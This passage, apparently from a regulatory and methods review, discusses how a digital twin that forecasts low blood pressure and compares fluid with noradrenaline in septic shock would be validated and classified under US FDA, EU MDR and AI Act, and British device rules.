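| Consequence of a wrong answer | Medium: staff may respond late, though the alarm still sounds | Severe: excess fluid, a dangerous heart rhythm or poor blood supply to the organs, possibly death |
| Model risk | Medium-low | High |

Both influence ratings are open to dispute. Trials have not settled the choice between fluid and noradrenaline, so a doctor who sees a 40% risk with one and 10% with the other has little other evidence to weigh against those figures. A manufacturer could still call the treatment advice low-influence because the doctor makes the final decision. The forecast's rating depends on how the hospital uses it. If managers let nurses check patients with a low forecast less often, the forecast has more influence, and the hospital needs stronger evidence even though the software is the same.

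For the forecast, a hospital should expect:

- tests of the code, the units, the numerical error and the time stamps on incoming data;
- comparisons of forecasts with measured pressures in patients from hospitals that did not supply the development data, including whether a 30% forecast comes true about 30% of the time;
- separate results for groups who may respond differently, such as older patients, and for different stages of the illness;
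- tests of what the twin does when a sensor fails or a laboratory result arrives late.

For the treatment advice, it should expect all of that and also:

- a written account of why the developers believe that a change in pressure after treatment was due to the treatment;
- comparisons of the predicted response with the measured one after staff gave fluid or raised the noradrenaline, over the full range of doses the twin may recommend;
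- a check, for each patient, that the ranking of the two treatments survives the uncertainty in that patient's data;
- evidence that the predictions still hold when a hospital treats septic shock differently from the hospitals in the development data;
- a study of what happens to patients when clinicians see the advice, with outcomes beyond the next hour.

The last item is included because a good pressure reading is useful only as a means to a better outcome for the patient. Vallée warns that a twin aimed at a short-term measure may improve that measure while making the patient's eventual outcome worse. Such studies are feasible in intensive care. Vallée cites randomised evaluations of software that keeps updating a model of a patient's blood sugar and recommends insulin doses.

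### A validation statement

Vallée proposes that publications and applications to regulators include a short statement of what a twin has been validated for, much as the maker of a measuring instrument declares its operating range. The statement names the patients, the time horizon, the treatments or decisions the twin supports, the uncertainty in its output and the conditions in which it is known to fail. For the septic shock twin, with invented results, it might read:

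> This twin forecasts whether mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within one hour in adults with septic shock who have an arterial pressure line and are receiving noradrenaline. We tested version 2.1 on 1,100 patients at two hospitals that were not involved in its development. When the twin forecast a 25% to 35% risk, the pressure fell below 65 mmHg in 29% of cases. The 90% prediction range contained the measured pressure 87% of the time, but only 74% of the time in the first two hours after admission. The forecast should not be used for children, pregnant patients or patients on mechanical heart support, or when pressure readings have been missing for more than 15 minutes. The twin's comparison of fluid with noradrenaline is exploratory, and we have not validated it.

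This would provide some of what clinicians asked for in the Dutch interviews, especially warnings about when not to use a model. But it is one researcher's proposal, and Vallée offers no evidence that such a statement changes what people do at the bedside. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to read it. The software could enforce parts of it, for example by hiding the forecast when the arterial line is disconnected. Calling the treatment comparison exploratory protects nobody if the 40% and 10% still appear on the screen, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer to turn off that display until there is evidence to support it.

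### Patients who differ and models that keep changing

V&V 40 and the FDA guidance only partly fit a twin. The guidance covers models built on physics or physiology and leaves out stand-alone machine learning. For models that combine the two, Pathmanathan recommended separating the learned part from the rest as far as possible and assessing each with the appropriate methods. That can miss errors caused by how the parts interact. If the learned part slightly overestimates how constricted the blood vessels are, and the physiological equations magnify the error, both parts could pass their own tests while the twin gives bad advice.

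V&V 40 also implicitly assumes that engineers can compare a model with controlled laboratory tests. No laboratory rig reproduces a patient with septic shock, so the FDA guidance allows more use of animal and clinical data.

Guidance on AI does not yet fill the gap. The FDA's 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, describes a similar seven-step method and discusses how to keep a model credible over time, but it concerns drugs and biological products. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) describes drug-trial twins that developers train, validate and lock before applying them to the trial, whereas a bedside twin has to keep updating.

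The twin also has to work for a patient nobody has tested it on. Galappaththige and colleagues suggest validating the model again for every new patient, fitting it to some of the patient's data and checking it against the rest. In 2022 they knew of no tool that did this automatically. Their work concerned models built from medical images, but the idea suits intensive care, where the monitor shows an hour after each forecast whether the pressure fell. After a day, staff could see how well the twin had done for this patient, but they would learn much less about its predictions for treatments the patient did not receive.

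The National Academies committee, which considered these problems across all fields that use digital twins, concluded that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification must continually adapt as the patient, the data, the model and the decision change. It wanted developers to build these processes into a twin from the start. It found no agreed standards for reporting them. The committee addressed its recommendations to US federal agencies, not to manufacturers or hospitals. It recommended that agencies make this work an integral part of new digital twin programmes, and that the National Institutes of Health fund research on measurement error, on clinical measurements that vary over time, and on the safety of systems that act without a clinician. The committee listed continual validation among the subjects that still need research, so its report does not give hospitals a finished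 method.

Some of the difficulty eases if a manufacturer separates updates to the patient estimate from changes to the model. The septic shock twin revises its estimate of the patient every 15 minutes by a fixed rule. Developers can test that rule by replaying whole hospital stays, with some readings delayed or removed, and checking whether the estimates stay accurate to the end. Vallée recommends testing the updating process this way because small errors can build up while the twin's output still looks plausible. Changing the rule or the equations produces a new model, and the manufacturer has to decide which earlier results still apply.

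Replaying past hospital stays tests a twin only under the conditions those patients experienced. The committee's chapter *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) notes that a real system can move into states far from those its developers had in mind when they first checked the model. A patient whose heart begins to fail on the third day of septic shock could enter such a state when staff most need advice.

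## Deciding whether the twin is a medical device in the United States

A US manufacturer may have to show the FDA evidence before selling the septic shock twin, depending on whether the twin is legally a medical device. Software intended to help diagnose or treat a disease is normally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device, so manufacturers can sell it without FDA review.

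The septic shock twin does not qualify for this exception because it fails at least three of the law's four criteria, and a product must meet all four. The reasons still matter, because some changes to the design, or to what the manufacturer claims for the product, would make it qualify.

### The four criteria

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding and a court could read the statute differently, but a manufacturer that departs from it risks enforcement action.

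| Criterion | What the software must do | The septic shock twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signals | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system | Fails, because it analyses blood pressure from the bedside monitor |
| 2. Medical information | Display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines | Fails for the stream of pressures, though laboratory results and age would pass |
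| 3. Recommendations | Support a health professional or give them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Depends on how it presents its predictions |
| 4. Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. A single blood pressure reading of 120/80 is medical information, but software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to spot a deteriorating patient is a device, even if it takes them from the patient's record. The twin would therefore still be a device if it read stored values every 15 minutes instead of the live trace.

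**Medical information.** This criterion adds little for the twin, because the FDA treats the same stream of pressures as a signal, not as medical information. The twin's other inputs, such as the patient's diagnosis and laboratory results, meet the criterion.

The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a specific instruction. A screen that shows a 40% risk of low blood pressure with fluid and 10% with more noradrenaline could pass as a ranked list, but an instruction for the nurse to raise the noradrenaline to a stated dose would fail.

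The forecast has a weaker case for avoiding regulation as a device if it triggers an alert. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. Many of the Jordanian clinicians, however, accepted alerts more readily than treatment advice.

Software can compare treatments without being a medical device. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, lists predicting a patient's response to treatment among the functions the FDA regulates. But one of the FDA's examples of unregulated software predicts which class of over-the-counter allergy drug will help a particular patient most.

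**Independent review.** The FDA recommends telling users what the software is for, what data it needs, how it was developed and tested, and which of the patient's data are missing. The twin's manufacturer could supply all this, but some of it would be hard to make useful because a doctor cannot independently check the twin's estimate of circulating blood volume. Even a perfect explanation would not meet this criterion if the software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the FDA reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A prediction about the next hour that is replaced every 15 minutes would almost certainly count as time-sensitive.

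### Changes that would alter the answer

The table applies the FDA's reading to possible changes in the twin.

| Change | Effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a notice that the doctor makes the final decision | None on the signals or the urgency | Device |
| Explain every recommendation in full | Helps with review, but staff still lack time | Device |
| Remove alerts and show both treatments with their risks | May meet the recommendations criterion | Device |
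| Have staff type in one pressure reading | May meet the signals and information criteria | Device, because the decision is still urgent |
| Run once a day on laboratory results and list fluid options for a stable patient | May meet all four | Possibly not a device |

The last row resembles one of the FDA's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. Such a product could still be a twin, since it could update its model of the patient every day. It would not help much in septic shock, where the patient's needs change within the hour.

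According to Ran Chen, in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that quickly retrieves relevant patient information can remain unregulated even in an emergency department. A manufacturer could therefore sell, as unregulated software, a screen that gathers the patient's laboratory results, and add the twin's forecast as a device. The FDA then assesses the device part of the combined product.

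Software that meets all four criteria can still be regulated as a device. The statute lets the US health secretary bring software back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device also stays regulated.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Steven Gonzalez and Jennifer Newberger found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on such substantial changes.

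The biggest change is for software that offers only one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated it as a device because the agency thought clinicians needed a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

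This is *enforcement discretion*, meaning the product is still legally a device but the FDA chooses not to act. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw the concession later. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The septic shock twin would not qualify for the concession, because a doctor could reasonably choose either fluid or noradrenaline.

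The FDA also dropped its statement that a risk score for a specific disease automatically fails the recommendations criterion. It now does not plan to regulate some scores, such as the estimated risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A prediction of a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains regulated. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the boundary lies between 24 hours and 90 days, but a one-hour forecast is clearly regulated.

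The FDA changed its treatment of automation bias less. It still worries that clinicians will follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and that urgency makes both more likely. It now discusses this under the independent-review criterion instead of the recommendations criterion. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with a single 2004 aeronautics paper, although doctors routinely make urgent decisions.

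Law firms disagreed about how the FDA had changed its treatment of urgent decisions. In *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), Sheppard Mullin reported that the agency had relaxed the time-critical factor, allowing software to do more without being a device. Covington read the change as a move from one criterion to another that left the overall approach the same.

The guidance supports Covington's reading. The FDA removed the general discussion of urgency from the recommendations criterion, as Sheppard Mullin reported, but it states under the independent review criterion that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify. Software must meet every criterion to be exempt.

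Commentators in the National Law Review noticed that the FDA's first version of the text, dated 6 January, still had at least one passage tying urgency to the recommendations criterion, perhaps by oversight. On 29 January the FDA replaced it with a corrected version, whose revision note describes the deletion of a reference to time-critical decisions as a minor correction. Several examples in the corrected text still cite both criteria for urgent software, but the result is the same under either criterion.

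### Too strict or too loose

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The statute does not mention urgency or require software to offer several options. In April 2024 Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and Senator Bill Cassidy asked the agency to justify its reading with evidence. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* also argues that hospitals may hesitate to use decision support if they cannot predict which ordinary features will make it a device, or who must validate it and report harm.

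The critics have a reasonable case on the wording. Congress's test is whether the software is intended to let a clinician review the basis for its advice, and a manufacturer could argue that a doctor trained on the twin beforehand already knows that basis. The FDA's reading is also reasonable, because knowing how a model works in general is different from checking its advice for a particular patient while their blood pressure is falling.

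Others think the FDA has now loosened its oversight too much. Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland warn in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could reach clinics without FDA vetting, which the earlier policy would probably have required. They call for trials that track doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. Gonzalez and Newberger consider the FDA's past oversight of low-risk software too conservative, but they also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are concerned about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

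This dispute changes little for the septic shock twin that analyses a live arterial pressure feed. Congress itself wrote the signals criterion, so that twin is a device under either side's interpretation. The dispute would matter for the version in which staff type in one pressure reading. If a court rejected the FDA's view of urgency, a manufacturer might be able to sell that version without review, even though its advice could do just as much harm.

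### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a manufacturer reaches the US market mainly by one of three routes.

- *Clearance*, known as 510(k), suits a product that resembles one already on the market. The manufacturer shows that the new product has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the existing one.
- *New classification*, known as De Novo, is for a product of low or moderate risk with no suitable predecessor. The FDA decides which controls are enough to manage its risk, and later products of the same type can then seek clearance.
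- *Premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

A new FDA classification can affect a whole group of products. In September 2026, Amanda Blankenship reported in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the FDA had put this type of software in class II, the middle device class, and set rules for similar tools in the future.

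The two uses of the septic shock twin might need different regulatory routes. For the forecast, the manufacturer could look for a predecessor, such as Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which the FDA classified in 2018. That device uses the arterial pressure trace to estimate how likely a patient's mean pressure is to fall below 65 mmHg. The FDA might still find that a model that keeps refitting itself to one patient raises new safety questions and therefore needs a new classification.

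The comparison of fluid with noradrenaline has a different purpose from the forecast, so a cleared forecast would be a poor predicate device for it. The comparison would need a new classification if the FDA thought that specific controls could manage its risk, and premarket approval if not. Chen advises companies with borderline products to consult the agency in advance through its Q-Submission programme.

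According to Chen, the manufacturer's continuing duties after the product goes on sale include running a quality system, registering with the FDA, and reporting harmful events, corrections and removals. A manufacturer that expects to revise the model can ask the FDA to agree in advance to a plan for the changes.

### HeartFlow as a worked case

HeartFlow's FFRCT, the CT-based software for narrowed heart arteries, is a patient-specific model that has got through this system. The FDA's guidance gives software of this kind as an example of a device, because it analyses a medical image and produces a specific diagnostic result. Adding a better explanation of its results would not make the software exempt, since analysing a medical image is enough to disqualify it.

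HeartFlow had no suitable predecessor, so it took the new-classification route, and the FDA placed the software in class II in 2014. The controls for that type of product include software testing, clinical data that compare the calculated result with an accepted measurement, and labelling that describes the software's limits. HeartFlow could compare its calculated value with an accepted measurement in the same patient, because cardiologists could already pass a wire into the artery and measure the pressure on each side of the narrowing.

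The twin's manufacturer could check the forecast against the monitor's readings in much the same way. It could not produce evidence like HeartFlow's for the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline, because there is no such measurement to check that comparison against.

### Evidence and the unfinished AI guidance

A model that keeps updating does not fit easily into the FDA's system. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that the agency built its rules for static devices with specific uses. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage the software throughout its life.

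According to HLC's *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's structure openly, validate it in representative groups of patients, address bias early and monitor its performance after sale. These expectations would add to the FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models, which already covers the evidence for the physiological part of the twin.

The AI guidance was still a draft in October 2026, although HLC writes about it as though it were in force. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 but did not finish it. Nick Paul Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Industry has been lukewarm, and two large trade associations argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, as Mark McCarty reported in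 *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (2025).

In August 2026 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. That could affect a twin that writes explanations of its advice for the nurse, though not one that shows only calculated risks.

### A hospital that builds its own twin

The four criteria depend on what software is for, and they make no exception for software that a hospital writes for its own patients. The septic shock twin would therefore be a device even if a hospital built it. The hospital would then have to work out whether it had taken on a manufacturer's duties, including premarket review, quality control and reporting.

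FDA rules apply less clearly to a hospital that builds its own twin than to a company. The rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. That wording fits a doctor who adapts an instrument better than a hospital whose entire intensive-care staff use a model written by its data team. The hospital's claim to the exemption would be weaker still if it supplied the twin to other hospitals. Testing the twin's advice on patients may also require the FDA's permission as well as ethical review, because studies of devices that pose a significant risk need both.

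RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. Because it would apply to academic centres, a smaller hospital that adapted a published model might not benefit.

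Even if the FDA did not regulate a hospital's twin, patients could still sue for malpractice, and federal anti-discrimination rules would still apply to their care.

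## Meeting the rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers software that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis. EU law has no equivalent of the US exception for advice that a clinician can check, so both uses of the septic shock twin are medical devices in the EU, however well the screen explains its figures. The device's risk class determines who has to check it before sale.

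### Rule 11 and the septic shock twin

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under classification Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

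The rule also puts software that monitors the body in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put almost any treatment advice in intensive care into class III, because nearly every decision there could contribute to a death. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national representatives, reads it less strictly in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). As RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains, the guidance combines the patient's condition with the significance of the information. For a patient in a critical condition, software is in class III if its information leads directly to treatment, class IIb if it guides care less directly, for example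 by picking up early signs of trouble, and class IIa if it only lists options.

On this reading, the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline belongs in class III. Septic shock is a critical condition, and a doctor who sees a 40% risk beside one treatment and 10% beside the other may act on it within minutes. Showing a risk beside each option does more than list the options, though a manufacturer could argue that the twin only informs the doctor and so belongs in class IIa. The forecast fits class IIb better, since a nurse uses it to decide whom to check sooner.

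A single product that forecasts and compares treatments is in class III, and the manufacturer cannot lower it to class IIb by calling the whole product a monitor. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that the coordination group reserves the monitoring rule for software intended only for monitoring. When more than one rule applies to a product, the strictest one determines its class.

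OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) points out that the software's class depends on what the manufacturer claims it does. How the software works hardly affects its class. The same code could be class IIb with the comparison switched off and class III with it switched on.

### The independent assessment

A manufacturer of a class I device can usually declare for itself that the device meets the rules. For a device in class IIa or above, the manufacturer needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

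The notified body generally checks the documentation of a sample of a manufacturer's class IIb devices, but of every class III device. The manufacturer of a class III device also normally has to run a clinical investigation, a study of the device in patients, unless it can rely on evidence from a closely equivalent device already on the market. No such device exists for the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline, so in practice the EU could require much the same evidence for it as US premarket approval would.

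Assessment continues after a device is sold. Notified bodies audit manufacturers every year, and certificates last at most five years. Manufacturers must also collect data on how the device performs in use and report serious incidents. The MDR places few such duties on hospitals.

### A hospital that builds its own twin

The MDR lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. Article 5(5) sets these conditions:

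- the device meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, or the hospital publishes its reasons where it does not fully meet them;
- the hospital develops and uses it under a suitable quality management system;
- the hospital does not pass it to another legal entity;
- no equivalent product on the market meets the needs of these patients well enough, and the hospital documents why;
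- the hospital records the design, purpose and performance of the device in enough detail for the authorities to check it, and publishes a declaration that identifies it;
- the hospital reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

The exemption excludes production on an industrial scale, and member states may restrict particular types of device.

A university hospital could easily meet the fourth condition today, because no certified twin that compares treatments for septic shock is on the market. If one became available, the hospital would have to show why its patients needed the in-house version instead. The hospital would lose the exemption if it shared the software with a neighbouring hospital under separate ownership or sold it through an industrial partner.

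The exemption is clearer for hospitals than US law, but it removes the outside check from the twins hospitals build themselves, which may need it most. A small data team would have to judge for itself whether its comparison of two treatments was safe enough to use.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in every sector, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. The septic shock twin is high-risk because its learned part makes it an AI system, it is itself a medical device, and a notified body must assess it. A twin built only from physiological equations might fall outside the Act, because the legal definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output. The manufacturers of two twins that gave the same advice could then have different legal duties.

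In June 2025, the coordination group and the board of national AI authorities published joint guidance on the two laws. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR, and manufacturers can build the new controls into their existing quality system. One notified body can assess both sets of requirements together.

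Manufacturers of medical devices already have to manage risk. The AI Act asks them to extend this to risks specific to AI, and it adds more detailed duties:

- **Risk management.** The manufacturer looks for foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, throughout the product's life. For the twin, an obvious misuse is reading the 30% forecast as the risk of doing nothing.
- **Data quality.** The data for building and testing the model must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places where hospitals will use it. Records from two university hospitals might not represent a small unit that gives noradrenaline later.
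- **Logging.** The system automatically records events so that people can trace what happened. A useful log would show that version 2.1 displayed 40% and 10% at 14:15, and that the latest laboratory result was three hours old.
- **Human oversight.** The design must let staff understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.
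- **Accuracy and robustness.** The manufacturer states how accurate the system is in its instructions and makes it resistant to errors and cyberattacks.

Under the Act, the hospital becomes a *deployer* with its own duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, and report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and ensure that the data it controls suit the system's purpose. In intensive care, these data are the feeds from monitors, pumps and the laboratory.

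Two of these duties address complaints from the interview studies. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the Jordanian intensive-care nurse's complaint that nurses carry risk without authority. If a hospital made bedside nurses responsible for overseeing the twin, it would have to let them reject the twin's advice, even when a doctor preferred to follow it. Employers must also inform staff and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, so the law would support the Swedish homecare worker who asked about the union.

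These high-risk duties probably would not apply to a twin that a hospital built in-house, because they depend on the device needing a third-party assessment. That hospital could therefore have fewer obligations under the AI Act than one that bought a certified product.

### What is in force in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the package of changes, the "digital omnibus", in November 2025, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of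 harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule or document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11 | Applies |
| Guidance on classifying software, and on combining the two laws | Published or revised in June 2025; not binding |
| AI Act: supporting staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
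| Commission guidelines on avoiding duplicate work under both laws | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Revision of the device regulations | Proposed; Parliament and Council have yet to negotiate |

Under the softer duty on staff knowledge, a hospital must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of the AI they use, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer sells its first twin in June 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. That gives it a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

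The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves convenience. This change does not help the twin's manufacturer, because the twin is itself the device.

Other changes could reduce the duties before they begin. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the device regulations already give equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching part of the AI Act. The omnibus also lets manufacturers test AI devices in hospitals before selling them, under the AI Act's testing rules, but the MDR's rules on clinical studies still apply.

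Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament had proposed moving all product laws to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties apply only indirectly, through each sector's own rules. Only machinery was moved. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body, wrote that the Council, which represents national governments, had succeeded in keeping the AI Act and device law in parallel, and that the industry would now argue its case in the revision of the device regulations.

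### The revision of the device regulations

That revision began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025. The proposal would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act.

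Lawyers disagree about how the proposal would change Rule 11. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software would drop into lower classes, where it would not need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and says almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The disagreement matters most to makers of apps for mild conditions. A twin that advises on septic shock would very probably need a notified body under either interpretation, because septic shock can be fatal.

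The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records that by June 2026 several governments supported a single set of rules for AI devices, though some wanted the device law to contain its own AI requirements. The Council announced its negotiating position on 8 December. According to the Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026), the position would end routine recertification every five years for most products, with a one-off reassessment of higher-risk ones such as artificial heart valves. It would also streamline the rules for AI devices and create a tailored exemption for hospitals that make devices for unmet clinical needs.

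Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Negotiations can start only after the full Parliament adopts its position, which it aims to do in early 2027. If the new law is not in place by August 2028, AI devices will come under the high-risk duties at least for a time.

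TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the lighter regime's reduction in independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern fits a digital twin, whose accuracy can fall as patients and treatments change. Yearly audits and the data collected during use become more important when a certificate has no end date.

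### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, Great Britain kept the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the directives that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software with a medical purpose as a device, whether or not it uses AI.

Great Britain's old classification rules have no Rule 11. They put software that monitors vital signs for immediate danger in class IIb, so the septic shock forecast needs an independent assessment there too. Treatment advice sold separately, working only from laboratory results and notes, could fall into class I, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The MHRA has planned for years to bring these rules closer to the international approach, so a manufacturer needs to check which version applies when it sells. Great Britain still accepts many devices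 with a CE mark, so a company that has been through the EU process may not have to repeat it.

Since June 2025, stricter British rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents sooner. The British regulations have largely not covered twins that a hospital builds solely for its own patients, because they focus on products placed on the market. NHS standards on clinical risk still apply to these twins.

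The MHRA's testing programme for AI devices, the AI Airlock, started in 2024. In it, manufacturers work through hard regulatory questions about their products with the regulator and the NHS in a supervised setting. The first group included software that predicts outcomes for people with chronic lung disease. A digital twin's manufacturer could use the programme to find out what evidence the regulator would accept for a comparison of treatments, though taking part does not give a product permission for sale.

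In September 2025 the MHRA set up a commission of clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to advise it on new rules. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have a complaint or a commercial interest, so the figure is a poor measure of general opinion.

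The final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), which helped with the work, lists among the report's recommendations monitoring throughout a device's life, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. The government and the MHRA have yet to decide which recommendations to adopt. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees health research in England, told the commission that hospitals need clearer guidance on when work with AI counts as research. A hospital that tested a twin in the background of ordinary care would face that uncertainty.

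### The same twin in three systems

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of low blood pressure | Device, probably through clearance | Class IIb, notified body | Class IIb, independent assessment |
| Fluid or noradrenaline | New classification or premarket approval | Class III, notified body and normally a clinical investigation | Depends on the product; class I is possible for advice sold separately |
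| Twin built by the hospital | Still a device; the hospital's duties are uncertain | Exempt from certification under conditions | Largely outside the device regulations |
| Rules specific to AI | Draft guidance | AI Act duties from August 2028 | Recommendations only |

All three systems regulate a twin that reads live blood pressure. They differ more over software that only advises.

### Where the rules fit badly

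No EU or British device law has a category called "digital twin", but existing rules can still apply. For example, a company that sold the septic shock twin in Germany without a certificate would be breaking the law. The main problem is that these rules assume a product that behaves the same way for everyone.

A twin becomes specific to a patient only after the hospital switches it on. The MDR has a category for custom-made devices, such as a crown that a dentist orders for one person, but it excludes mass-produced products that users adapt. The notified body therefore assesses the general software and the evidence from past patients. The accuracy figures that the AI Act requires in the instructions also describe a population. Neither law clearly requires the twin to show how well it has been predicting for the current patient, although a notified body could ask for this as part of risk management.

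Continuous updating does not affect the certificate as long as the twin revises only its estimate of the patient. If it also adjusted its own equations, it would gradually become a different product from the one that was certified. The AI Act addresses this by letting manufacturers specify future changes in advance, and *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 2025 guidance on the two laws covers such changes. A hybrid twin may update both its patient estimate and its equations at once, and the manufacturer has to show the notified body how the two kinds of updating are separated.

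Products that mix monitoring with advice are even harder to classify, because the class depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose and staff may use the product for something else. Suppose a manufacturer certifies only the forecast, in class IIb, and an intensive-care unit then writes a protocol telling nurses to increase noradrenaline whenever the forecast exceeds 30%. The unit is now using the forecast to choose a treatment, without the evidence that class III would have required, although the forecast was never designed to compare treatment options.

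Under both EU laws, an organisation that changes a product's purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties, so the protocol could make the hospital the legal manufacturer of a class III device. The omnibus requires the original supplier to share technical documents and known failures in such cases. Other laws, including the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, determine who compensates a patient harmed by the protocol.

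## Testing forecasts against what happened to patients

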